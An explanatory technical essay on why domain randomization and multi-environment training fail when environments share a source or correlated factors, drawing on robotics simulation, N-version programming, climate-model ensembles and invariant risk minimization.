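# Why randomizing over training environments fails when their variation is correlated

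## What training on many environments assumes

A machine-learning system often has to work in places its builders never tried, such as a stranger's house or another hospital. A common way to prepare it is *multi-environment training*, which means training one system on data or tasks from several settings in the hope that the place of deployment will look like one more of them. Roboticists mostly do this in simulation, where new settings are easy to create. *Domain randomization* is a form of this training in which the simulator's parameters, such as friction or the color of the walls, are drawn at random for each episode (one attempt at the task).

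Training in randomized simulations predates deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and motors in 1995 and transferred the result to a real robot. Two years later, Jakobi argued that controllers that succeed reliably under such noise will transfer no matter how inaccurate the simulation is. His claim holds only under certain conditions on what varies and how.

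Suppose a team wants a household robot to take a mug from a cupboard and put it on the counter. The team builds 100 simulated kitchens, all on one physics engine (software that computes how bodies move and collide), and trains the robot in them. Each kitchen is an *environment*, a setting in which a system is trained or tested. A *factor of variation* is anything that can differ between kitchens, such as the floor plan, the friction of the counter, the position of the camera, or the shape of the handles. The *source* of a group of environments is whatever produced them, here the team with its engine. A *shared factor* is a factor of variation that stays fixed, or changes together, across environments that the training treats as independent.

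Real projects look much like this. *RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) combines 10 floor plans with 12 decorating styles to make 120 kitchens in the physics engine MuJoCo. Its successor, *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), uses 50 floor plans and 50 styles to make 2,500 kitchens.

### The domain randomization objective

Write ξ for the list of parameters that define one simulated kitchen (masses, friction coefficients, time delays, surface colors) and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the team draws them. A policy π is a rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. Its expected return J(π, ξ) is the total reward it collects on average in kitchen ξ, usually with later rewards counting for less. Domain randomization then solves the following problem:

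maximize over policies π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes J for one fixed ξ. Training on many environments differs only in maximizing the average of J over p(ξ). The team chooses p(ξ), most often a uniform distribution over a range for each parameter.

Maximizing average reward allows a policy to do better in some environments by doing worse in others. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, trained a simulated running robot over a range of friction and mass values. The resulting policy favored low friction and sacrificed performance at other values. On the range it had trained on, it earned an average reward of 3,864, while a policy trained without randomization earned 5,659. The problem disappeared with a different friction range, and Vinitsky and colleagues attributed it partly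 to the difficulty of the optimization. Even so, a wide p(ξ) is not enough by itself to produce a policy that works across it.

A developer who trains on collected data does not choose p(ξ); the collection process determines it. The developer has N environments, such as recordings from N real kitchens or scans from N hospitals, and maximizes the average return or accuracy over them. Unlike the owner of a simulator, the developer cannot generate a new kitchen at will or check the code to see which parameters vary and which stay fixed. The developer has to use records, if any exist, to infer what the environments have in common.

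### An early success

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the method could work on a real robot with no real training images. They trained a neural network to estimate the position of an object on a table from a single camera picture. This was supervised learning, so prediction error took the place of return. For every training image they drew afresh:

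- the number and shape of distracting objects, and the position and texture of everything on the table
- the textures of the table, floor, background and robot
- the camera's position, angle and field of view
- the number, position and properties of the lights, and the noise in the image

The textures were flat colors, gradients and checker patterns, with no attempt at realism. The table height and the renderer never changed, and the camera stayed within a 10 by 5 by 10 centimeter box around the real camera's approximate position.

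On 480 webcam photographs of eight geometric shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm. Tobin and colleagues then connected two of their most consistently accurate detectors to off-the-shelf motion-planning software on a Fetch robot, which found and picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials. Randomization was therefore responsible only for transferring object detection to the real world, not for the robot's movements.

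Their ablations show how much the result depended on varying the right factors. Leaving distracting objects out of training raised the error on real scenes that contained such objects from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. Accuracy also fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures. The success looks less surprising because many of the visible differences between the simulated and real pictures were in factors that the training had varied, such as texture, which was drawn at random for each object. The fixed table height did no harm as long as the real table stood at that height.

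### Support

The usual justification for domain randomization is that the real environment has positive probability under the training distribution. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, write this as p(ξ_real) > 0, where ξ_real is the parameters of the real world. When parameters are continuous, any single point has probability zero, so they instead require positive probability on a region around ξ_real where no policy's performance changes much. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, require the target's parameters to lie inside the randomized set. They add that there is no clear guidance on designing the randomization.

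Randomizing over simulators enlarges the set of inputs a model can learn from. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the larger set as the union of the inputs each simulator in the family can generate, instead of only those a single simulator can generate.

A positive probability can still be very small. Suppose a policy works in the real kitchen only if training included a kitchen with every parameter in the right tenth of its range. If parameters are drawn uniformly and independently, one kitchen in a hundred qualifies with two parameters, and one in ten billion with ten. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes the general point that this probability shrinks exponentially in high dimensions, so choosing the distribution requires strong prior knowledge of the real world.

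*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen and Hu, 2021) models the simulator as a set of environments with tunable parameters and proves that transfer can succeed under mild conditions without any real training data. Policies that remember what has happened so far play an important role in this result. But the bound for uniform randomization grows as N³ log N in the number N of candidate simulators, according to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025). A trained network may well interpolate between kitchens and so not need a near-copy of the real one. In that case, transfer depends on how the network generalizes, and the support of the training distribution alone does not guarantee it.

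Support can also fail because the vector ξ has entries only for what the simulator can represent. If real drawers stick in damp weather and the simulator has no parameter for damp, no choice of p(ξ) will cover a sticking drawer. Some methods adjust p(ξ) during training, but they can only adjust parameters that exist.

### Independence

The independence assumption is that each training environment is a separate draw from the distribution that deployment environments will also come from. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) explicitly assumes N training environments drawn independently from an unknown distribution. It then derives an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on a policy's expected cost in new environments from the same distribution. As in an opinion poll, the average over N independent draws is close to the true average. How close depends on N and on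 how much freedom the learner had to fit those particular draws.

With 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, Majumdar and colleagues could guarantee that a small drone would cross a new course without collision at an expected rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. The guarantee covers new courses drawn from the same distribution as the training courses. It extends to a netted area in a laboratory only if that area resembles such a draw. The 20 flights support that resemblance but cannot establish it for other places.

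Training environments can satisfy support without independence, or independence without support. A uniform p(ξ) might include every real kitchen without reflecting how common each kind is. Picking 100 homes at random from a city's register would give independent draws from that city's kitchens, but would probably miss some rare ones. Support concerns whether training could have included the deployment kitchen at all, while independence concerns whether the average score over the training kitchens predicts the score in the next one.

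Simulation rarely meets the independence assumption in full. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts robotics simulation with Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. In Procgen, researchers train on 200 levels drawn at random and test on the full range from the same generator, so the assumption holds by construction. In robotics, the survey notes, training and test environments do not come from the same underlying distribution, and researchers randomize only to bring them closer together.

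### Three forms of correlation

The 100 kitchens can violate these assumptions in three ways, and more than one may be present at once.

**A common source.** Environments from one source resemble each other. All of the team's kitchens share the engine's contact model, the rule that determines what forces arise when the gripper touches a handle. They also share the team's habits. Perhaps all the drawers run smoothly and nobody has hung a towel over the oven door. The kitchens may be independent draws given the team and the engine, but they are not independent samples of the world's kitchens, because they all depend on the same choice of source. The effective number of independent environments is therefore smaller than the number of kitchens. If the engine's contact model is wrong for real handles, the support assumption fails as well, because no training kitchen has the contact forces of a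 real one.

The physics that environments inherit from a shared engine matters in practice. Muratore and colleagues report notable differences when a policy trained in one engine, Vortex, ran in another, Bullet, and vice versa. They list numerical solvers and models of friction and contact among the typical causes, and the friction and contact models are decisive for robots that handle objects. The kitchens in RoboCasa share other sources besides physics. Four people gave the demonstrations from which the robot learned, and 1,592 of the 2,509 objects came from one text-to-3D service.

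Many training environments may still vary in only a few ways. A team building simulated kitchens to train a robot may randomize the floor plan, wall color and lighting but keep the camera at one height and the mug at one weight. The kitchens then differ, perhaps strikingly, but only in three factors out of dozens. Building 10,000 of them adds more combinations of those three factors without varying the others. Getting environments from different sources may not help, since ten teams using ten engines could all mount the camera at the same height. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, conclude that perturbations need not look realistic but must vary along dimensions that also vary in the real world.

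In RoboCasa365, Nasiriany and colleagues trained on 5 kitchens (five floor plans in one style), 25 (five floor plans in five styles) and 2,500 (fifty floor plans in fifty styles), and tested in ten separate simulated kitchens. Success on simple tasks was 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7%, respectively. Going from one style to five added ten points, while going from 25 kitchens to 2,500 added only about five. The smaller gain could have many causes, but 2,500 overstates the variety, because the kitchens combine 50 floor plans with 50 styles, and the floor plans are copied from homes for sale in five American metropolitan areas.

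Nasiriany and colleagues also disturbed other factors. A model trained on the full simulated data completed 40.6% of one set of multi-step tasks. Rewording the instructions barely changed this (38.3%), but shifting the cameras from their default poses lowered success to 28.8%, and adding noise to the starting angles of the robot's joints lowered it to 27.9%. These disturbances cannot be measured on the same scale as a change of kitchen, so the figures do not rank the factors. They do show that training in varied kitchens left the model sensitive to camera pose. For tests on a real robot, the team re-rendered the simulated data to match the real camera views. Adding that data to real demonstrations raised average success on four tasks from 61.8% to 79.8%, so the simulated kitchens were useful once the camera views had been matched by hand.

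**Factors that always change together.** Suppose that in the team's kitchens, white cabinets always have bar handles and wooden cabinets always have knobs. Both factors vary, so checking either one alone would reveal no problem. But no kitchen has white cabinets with knobs, so support holds for each factor separately but not for the combination. The robot could learn to choose its grip by cabinet color, a shortcut that works in all 100 kitchens.

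The usual explanation of why randomization works assumes that this case does not occur. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats relevant properties of a scene, such as an object's pose, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture, as independent random variables. Under that assumption, training encourages the network to ignore the texture if the right answer does not depend on it. That encouragement disappears when handle and color vary together.

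Bundling features this way is a natural way to build a simulator. For example, each RoboCasa style is a fixed combination of textures, appliances, cabinet panels and handles. Nasiriany and colleagues partly undo this by swapping in AI-generated textures for walls, floors, counters and cabinet panels. This separates color from handle shape, but the handles are still tied to the appliances.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested something close to the pure case with a one-legged hopping robot. In training, they multiplied the friction of all its body parts by one random number between 0.7 and 1.3. In the test, they multiplied the friction of some parts by 1.3 and the others by 0.7. Average reward fell from 2,662 on the training range to 1,636. The test also used the extremes of the range, so separating the factors may not explain the whole drop. The randomized policy still did far better than one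 trained without randomization, which scored 472.

### Why fresh kitchens from the same generator do not help

A careful team would test the robot in kitchens held back from training, or in 100 newly generated ones. This catches a policy that has memorized particular kitchens, but it cannot detect any of the three forms of correlation.

If u₀ is the engine's contact model and v is everything the team randomizes, the training reward estimates the average of J(π, u₀, v) over v. A newly generated kitchen has a new v but the same u₀, so the held-out score estimates the same average. Neither score measures the robot's return under the real contact model, u₁, and a larger test only makes the estimate of the u₀ average more precise. Camera height has the same problem, because every new kitchen lies in the same three-factor slice as the training kitchens. A policy that chooses its grip by the handle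 and one that chooses by the cabinet's color can choose the same grip in every kitchen the generator can produce. They then score the same on any number of generated kitchens, but choose different grips in a home with white cabinets and knobs.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found such ties throughout applied machine learning, including medical imaging and language processing. Models from one training procedure, differing only in an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, scored equivalently on held-out data from the training distribution but behaved differently on tests of conditions that matter in practice. Held-out data was also of limited use to Tobin and colleagues. They used held-out simulated images to guard against overfitting, but the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation and about 1.5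 cm in reality. They remark in a footnote that they could not validate on real data during training because they assumed none was available.

Leibovich and colleagues measured how well simulated tests predict real performance. They trained 60 grasping policies under 20 randomization schemes and ran each on a real arm, where success ranged from 0% to 92%. They ranked the policies by their scores in held-out simulated scenes, and again after combining those scores with a measure, based on about 100 real camera observations, of how unusual real images were for each network. The combined ranking agreed better with real performance in 87% of the comparisons. The improvement in rank correlation averaged 53% when the simulated test had no randomization but only 5% when it had heavy randomization, so the heavily randomized test was already quite informative by itself. However, that test used the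 same scenes for policies trained under many different schemes, and the scenes went beyond the training distribution of many of those policies. It also varied only what the camera sees and left mass and friction unchanged.

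## How a shared source reduces the number of independent environments

The amount of information the team loses by taking all 100 kitchens from one source depends on how much the robot's scores vary between sources, relative to how much they vary among kitchens from the same source.

### The effective number of environments

Take a fixed policy and write its score in kitchen j from source i as

Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_ij

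Here μ is the average score over all kitchens from all possible sources, which is what the team wants to know. The source effect a_i is how far scores in source i's kitchens tend to lie above or below μ, perhaps because its engine makes handles easy to grip. The individual effect b_ij covers whatever is peculiar to one kitchen. We assume all these effects average zero and are independent of one another.

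A score has total variance σ². The *within-source correlation* ρ is the share of σ² that comes from the source effects, so the source effects have variance ρσ² and the individual effects have variance (1−ρ)σ². This share is also the correlation between the scores in two kitchens from the same source.

Now average the scores of n kitchens from one source. The individual effects partly cancel, and their variance falls to (1−ρ)σ²/n. The source effect is the same number in every kitchen, so averaging does nothing to it:

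variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

For n independent kitchens the variance would be σ²/n. The *effective number of environments* is the number of independent kitchens that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

When n environments share a source and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective number of independent environments rises toward 1/ρ as n grows but never exceeds it. With ρ = 0.2, 10 kitchens from one source count as 3.6 independent kitchens, 100 as 4.8 and 1,000 as 5.0. At this correlation, six kitchens from six different sources count as more than any number from one source.

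The team cannot detect this from its own scores. Suppose σ is 10 percentage points and ρ is 0.2. Scores in the team's 100 kitchens differ only through the individual effects, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of 0.9 points, while the true figure is 4.6 points. With a single source, the team cannot estimate ρ because it has seen only one value of a_i.

The value of ρ depends on the policy and how it is scored, as well as on the kitchens. For example, an engine's contact model creates no source effect for a robot that only looks at things. The source effect is also not an error if the robot will work only in kitchens from that source, such as the identical kitchens of one hotel chain.

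The formula describes only how well an average over some kitchens approximates the average over all of them, so effective numbers appear in error bounds for unseen environments. Training maximizes the average over some kitchens, so the learner can fit the peculiarities of a source when the effective number is small. How much harm this does also depends on the learner.

### Dividing a budget between sources and environments

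With k sources and m environments from each, the source effects cancel too, and the effective number becomes

n_eff = km / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

Adding environments to the existing sources can never raise this number above k/ρ. Adding sources raises it without limit, but a new source usually takes more work than a new environment. The kitchen team can make another kitchen by running the generator once more, but to add a source it might have to hire a second group of designers or rebuild everything on another engine.

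Let a new source cost c₁ and each environment c₂. A budget B then pays for k = B/(c₁ + mc₂) sources, and the variance of the average is

(σ²/B) × (ρ + (1−ρ)/m) × (c₁ + mc₂)

Multiplied out, the last two factors contain one term that grows with m, ρc₂m, and one that shrinks with it, (1−ρ)c₁/m. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal:

m = √( c₁(1−ρ) / (c₂ρ) )

The best m does not depend on the budget, so a team with more money should buy more sources and keep the number of environments per source the same. If a source costs 100 times as much as an environment and ρ is 0.2, the best m is 20. With a budget of 12,000c₂, the choices compare as follows.

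| Environments per source | Sources | Total environments | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 10 | 109 | 1,090 | 389 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 417 |
| 40 | 85 | 3,400 | 386 |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 196 |
| 11,900 | 1 | 11,900 | 5 |

The plan with 200 environments per source has four times as many environments as the best plan but less than half the effective number. Plans close to the best one do nearly as well, which helps because the team will rarely know ρ in advance. If it planned for ρ = 0.2, it would lose about 12% of the achievable effective number if ρ were actually 0.05, and about 4% if ρ were 0.5.

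### Programs written separately from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before robot-learning researchers did. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them in parallel and acts on the majority's output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two of them fail on about three inputs in a million.

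Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. On a further million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent.

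Grouping the programs by university would not have revealed the cause of the common faults, because in the preliminary analysis each one appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, more than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot the angle of 180 degrees.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separate work is not enough. Imagine all the programs that people might write to a specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. On a given input, two separately written programs fail independently, each with probability θ(x). On an input drawn at random, the probability that both fail is

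E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the prediction if the two programs fail independently. The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Hard inputs therefore correlate the programs' failures, just as a shared engine correlates the kitchens. The correlation between two programs' failures is Var(θ)/(p(1−p)), where p = E[θ] is the average failure rate. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which p is 0.0058 and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the probability if their failures were independent. The correlation is then 0.64. By the formula for kitchens, any number of programs with this correlation count as at most 1.6 independent ones.

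Majority voting also has limits, although the effective number describes averaging and does not apply to voting exactly. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion takes five programs if they fail independently and 17 if their failures are correlated as Eckhardt and Lee assumed. If there are inputs on which more than half of all possible programs fail, no number of programs can push the failure rate to zero, because a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on those inputs.

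Using different development methods can lower the correlation. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gave each method its own difficulty function, so the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's equation becomes the covariance of two methods' functions, θ_A and θ_B. The covariance is small if the two methods find different inputs hard, and it can even be negative. For a system that works as long as any one of its programs works, they proved that, other things equal, it is best to use every available method and spread the programs over them as evenly as possible. With three methods, for example, five programs should be split two, two and one. Littlewood and colleagues caution that this result can fail for majority voting, and that a very different method is a poor choice if its programs are much less reliable.

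Voting among correlated programs still helps. Littlewood and colleagues report that in Knight and Leveson's data, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios did worse than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the entry test came from five agent systems and were in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many had the same geometry error, computing the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting among three programs cut the mean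 number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all the individual failures.

A team that wants independent programs has to know which differences between them matter. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They then compared the gain from majority voting with the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five programs realized the following shares of it:

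| What the group has in common or mixes | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

The language model was by far the most important source. Varying the prompt is the easiest way to get more programs, but it had almost no effect. Same-model groups were nevertheless more reliable in absolute terms than mixed ones (0.94 against 0.91), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the groups. As with the methods in Littlewood and Miller's analysis, whether a source is worth adding depends on more than its independence.

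### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often average the projections of many models, in the hope that the errors will cancel. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many separate models such a collection really contains. They took 24 models of the generation used in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and mapped each model's errors in reproducing the climate of 1979 to 1999, for 35 quantities such as rainfall and surface temperature. One of their two counts uses the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of correlations between the models' error maps:

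M_eff = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The effective number of independent models is 24 if the maps are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical. One method gave about 7.5, and a second gave about 9. For single quantities the number ranged from roughly 3 to 15, because the correlation depends on what one measures. One more model would add 1 to 1.5% to the information in the collection, while an independent one would add about 4%.

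Even these counts are too high, for two reasons. First, Pennell and Reichler subtracted from each map the part that resembled the average error of all 24 models before counting. With that part left in, the eigenvalue count dropped to between 3 and 4. Second, the eigenvalue formula gives a larger number than the formula derived for kitchens. If every pair of models has correlation r, it reduces to M/(1 + (M−1)r²), with r² where the kitchen formula has ρ. With the common error left in, two models' error maps had an average correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. Using these values for ρ in the kitchen formula, averaging 24 models is equivalent to averaging only 4.3 to 1.6 independent ones.

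Some of the models came from the same research center, but this explains little of the reduction. Leaving out six models that had a close relative from the same center or with shared code raised the effective number by less than 10%. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) found strong similarities between models from the same institution, and also between models that share an atmospheric component and between successive versions of one model. In *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, Knutti and colleagues (2013) found that most models in the next generation were strongly tied to their predecessors.

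More recently, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced such ties through the models' code. They examined 167 models, according to the science magazine *Eos*, and identified 12 main families. Their draft *Supplement* (2022) lists 3, 17 and 32 configurations from the CCM family in three successive rounds of the international model comparison.

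Unequal families make a plain average worse. If source i supplies a share s_i of the n environments, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ Σs_i² + (1−ρ)/n)

and the sum of squared shares is smallest when all the shares are equal. With ρ = 0.2, 100 kitchens split evenly among ten sources count as 36 independent ones. If one source supplies 91 of them and nine others supply one each, they count as 5.8. Much of the loss is avoidable, because the analyst can give each source a weight instead of each environment. Kuma and colleagues propose weights by family and by shared code for this purpose. Such weights partly removed a discrepancy between the last two generations of models in how much warming they project for a given rise in carbon dioxide.

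### Steady gains from more robot environments

Results from robot learning seem at first to contradict the ceiling of 1/ρ. In imitation learning, a robot learns from recorded demonstrations of a task. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, varied the numbers of training environments, objects and demonstrations, and measured how far the robot's score in new settings fell short of the maximum. The shortfall followed an approximate power law,

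shortfall = β · X^α (with α negative)

where X is the number of training environments, of objects, or of environment-object pairs. On such a curve, each doubling of X removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall, and the curve has no ceiling short of a perfect score.

With the environments and objects fixed, Lin and colleagues found no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. This part of the result fits the formula well. Demonstrations recorded in one room share that room as a source, so further recordings there soon add little.

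The power law in environments is harder to interpret because each curve had only six data points. Lin and colleagues recognized that some error might remain however much data they added, but judged six points too few to justify fitting a term for it. The fit therefore can't show whether the error keeps falling or levels off beyond the tested range. A small ρ would also be hard to notice, because at ρ = 0.01 the ceiling is 100 independent environments, and 30 environments still count as about 23 independent ones.

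A more basic problem is that test rooms chosen and equipped by the team that trained the robot share a source effect with the training rooms, just as freshly generated kitchens do. The test and training scores then differ only because of the rooms' individual effects, which cancel as n grows, whatever the value of ρ. We would therefore expect a steady power law within one team's rooms even if ρ were large. Measuring ρ would require testing the same policies in rooms that other laboratories had chosen and equipped, and comparing how much scores vary between laboratories with how much they vary within each one.

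Simulation makes it practical to train in many more environments, but the gains there have slowed. The RoboCasa365 success rates imply an exponent α of about −0.10 between 5 and 25 training kitchens, and about −0.02 between 25 and 2,500. Had the first exponent held, success with 2,500 kitchens would have been about 61%, not 44.7%. A shared source would produce this fivefold drop in the exponent if the test kitchens differed from the training kitchens in some fixed way. But only the increase from 25 to 2,500 kitchens added floor plans, and the learner may have been unable to use more variety, so these results are not enough to identify the cause.

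### Factors that are the same in every source

The formula counts only what varies. Suppose every source mounts the camera at the same height, and this raises the robot's scores by a constant amount c compared with real kitchens. The model becomes

Y_ij = (μ + c) + a_i + b_ij

and no analysis of the scores can separate c from μ. Because c is constant, it adds nothing to the variance between sources, and ρ does not register it. In the budget example, with 100 sources, an effective number of 417 and σ at 10 points, the standard error is 0.5 points. If c is 8 points, the estimate is 8 points too high and the standard error is still 0.5.

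Estimates of ρ can fall even when the training environments become less varied. If ten teams with different camera heights all adopt one team's height, their scores become more alike across sources. This reduces the variance of the source effects, which lowers ρ and raises the effective number of environments, even though the kitchens now cover fewer camera heights.

Knight and Leveson faced this limit when they checked their programs against a 28th that they presumed correct, because they would have missed a fault common to all 28. They thought such a fault very unlikely, and noted that it would only have strengthened their case against independence. Pennell and Reichler could measure the error common to all 24 climate models because they had observations of the climate. Detecting c likewise requires scores from real kitchens, or at least from one source that does not share the factor.

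## Why learners cannot discard features that never varied separately

In the team's kitchens, white cabinets always have bar handles and wooden ones always have knobs, so nothing in the training data favors choosing the grip by the handle over choosing it by the cabinet's color. Suppose instead that bar handles were on 80% of one designer's white cabinets and 90% of another's. Color would then predict the right grip better in one designer's kitchens than in the other's, while the handle would predict it equally well in both. *Invariance methods* use such differences between environments to decide which features a model should ignore.

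### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known of these methods and illustrates it with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can learn to call any green landscape a cow. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but may not in deployment. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable guide. A developer who pools and shuffles the photographs loses this information, so the method needs a record of which environment each example came from.

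Invariant risk minimization (IRM) divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If R_e(w∘Φ) is the average loss in environment e, the problem is:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

A small regression problem illustrates the constraint. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y in two environments, one with σ² = 10 and the other with σ² = 20. The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ together gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ²+1), which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best weight for X₂ alone also changes, but the best weight for X₁ alone is 1 in both environments. IRM therefore keeps X₁ and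 drops X₂, even though using X₂ as well would reduce the training error in both.

Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a separate optimization problem for each environment at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues' practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w at the number 1, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

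The derivative is zero in environment e if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss there. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the learner gives up for invariance.

### How many environments the linear case needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked when the solution of this problem really ignores spurious features. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so that any failure comes from the environments and the objective, not from small samples. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and two groups of normally distributed features depend on it:

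- invariant features z_c, with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment
- d_e spurious features z_e, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², both of which differ between environments

The learner sees only a mixture of the two groups, x = f(z_c, z_e). If f is linear, the means μ_e are linearly independent, and the number of training environments E is at most d_e, then the best solution of the IRM problem uses spurious features.

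The proof constructs a combination of spurious features that passes the test. For a single normal feature with class means ±m and variance v, the best weight is 2m/v. Take a weighted sum pᵀz_e, where p has length one. Its class means are ±pᵀμ_e and its variance is σ_e², so its best weight is the same in every training environment if, for some constant c,

pᵀμ_e = c·σ_e² for every training environment e

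This is a system of E linear equations in d_e unknowns, so it has a solution when E is at most d_e and the means are independent. The resulting sum satisfies the constraint and carries information about the label, so adding it to the invariant features lowers the training loss, and the optimum includes it. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several later methods, including risk extrapolation, which penalizes differences in loss between environments.

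With more than d_e environments there are more equations than unknowns, and every feasible solution ignores the spurious features if two non-degeneracy conditions hold. The first is that no environment's mean is an affine combination of the others (a weighted sum whose weights add up to one). With two spurious features and three environments, the three means must not lie on one line. The second condition, which concerns the noise, is that if μ_a = Σα_i μ_i, the ratio (σ_a² − Σα_i σ_i²)/(1 − Σα_i) differs between at least two environments. With exactly d_e + 1 environments the ratio is the same for all of them, so a developer whose environments differ in noise needs one more to be safe. If the noise is equal everywhere, d_e + 1 environments that meet the first condition are enough.

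Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a simulation with three invariant and six spurious features, and the results closely matched the theory. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the spurious ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlation with the label held. When the researchers reversed that correlation at test time, IRM trained on six or fewer environments failed about as badly as ordinary training, apart from an occasional success at six. IRM did far better with more than six environments, but it still often converged to the same solution as ordinary training unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

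If f is nonlinear, no such number of environments guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features close to the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as d_e grows, so it adds almost nothing to the IRMv1 objective. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, with the spurious correlations reversed, the predictor can be wrong on more than 97% of inputs. This proves that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

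### A combination that stays fixed

Rosenfeld and colleagues call their conditions mild because means drawn from any continuous distribution satisfy them with probability one. A shared factor can violate the first condition exactly, no matter how many environments there are.

Suppose the robot must tell whether a cabinet is open, and in the team's simulator an open cabinet looks darker than a closed one. Let the two spurious features be the darkness of the cabinet's left and right halves. The lamp is equally bright in every kitchen, but its position, h, varies, and moving it darkens one half and lightens the other. The features then have class means ±(1+h, 1−h), so their sum has mean ±2 for every h.

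Give both features, and one invariant feature with class means ±1, noise of variance 1. The sum has variance 2, so its best weight is 2·2/2 = 2 in every kitchen. It passes IRM's test however many kitchens the team adds, and it also passes risk extrapolation's, because the loss is the same in each kitchen. IRM does discard the difference between the two features, whose mean, ±2h, changes with the lamp. Now deploy the robot where cabinets have a light inside that comes on when they open, so that the class means become ±(−1, −1). The accuracies are:

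| Features used | Training kitchens | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the spurious features | 92% | 8% |
| Both | 96% | 28% |

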